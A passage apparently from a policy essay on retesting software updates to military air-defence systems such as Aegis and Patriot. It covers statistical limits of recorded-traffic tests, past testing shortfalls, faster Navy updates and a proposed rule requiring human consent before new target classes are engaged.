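A thorough retest would look for friendly tracks that the change has brought inside the envelope. Testers could run recorded air traffic through the old and new software and examine every track the two versions treat differently. They could then alter the recordings, for example by deleting a fighter's IFF replies or moving it just outside its corridor, because such rare cases are the dangerous ones. On Aegis they would also have to rerun each ship's doctrine statements, since an update can alter the speeds and classes that those statements test.

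But recordings are limited by how many flights they contain and where they were made. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 friendly flights match the criteria, testers need about 300,000 independent flights without a match. Even if none of the 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq campaign matched, that would establish only a rate below about 1 in 14,000. A recording from California also will not show how the atmosphere over the Red Sea affects a radar.

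The armed forces have often fallen short of this standard. In its report for 2014, DOT&E noted that the Navy had not acted on an earlier recommendation to finish testing and reporting on new Aegis versions before ships deployed with them. Hawley writes that Patriot's developers rarely had the time or money to redesign or retest after a late test exposed a problem. Live targets have also been scarce. According to Filipoff, the Navy fired fewer than 50 supersonic sea-skimming targets in the ten years after 2005, and an admiral said its East Coast units had gone almost 13 years without shooting down a supersonic target.

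Faster updates put more pressure on testing. In Breaking Defense's *Updating Navy warships at the speed of software*, two Navy Department leaders, James Day and Justin Fanelli, write that an update once had to wait for a maintenance period and a formal test event but can now reach a ship at sea much sooner. The Navy still relies on automated tests, and it tried at least some of the Red Sea changes on the Abraham Lincoln carrier group first. But officials have described the gains only for drones and missiles and have published no comparable results for friendly aircraft, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone checked for new false matches.

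Sherbinin and Gray write that developers in Ukraine update some frontline technology every night, so nobody could watch a new version for even one quiet week before the next replaced it. Small errors can have large effects. In 1997 a divide-by-zero error in the engineering software of the cruiser USS Yorktown left it without power for more than two hours.

Holding back every update until testers finish would also get people killed if it left ships unable to stop a new weapon. A sensible compromise would be to send out repairs such as the IFF correction after a short check. Updates that add a class of target would go out at once, but the computer would need a person's consent to engage those targets until the longer tests were complete.

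Congress may impose a stricter rule. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from June 2026, would bar the Pentagon from fielding the autonomous weapons it covers until DOT&E certified them. Testers would have to cover jamming and loss of communications, and retest after "any significant software update or change in operational environment". The smoothing change in the earlier example might not look significant to anyone, although it multiplied the chance of a false match by more than 200. Moving a ship from Californian waters to the Red Sea would more clearly count as a change of environment. Either criterion would be harder to apply when crews gradually use a mode more often, as Patriot crews did, because the change has no clear date.
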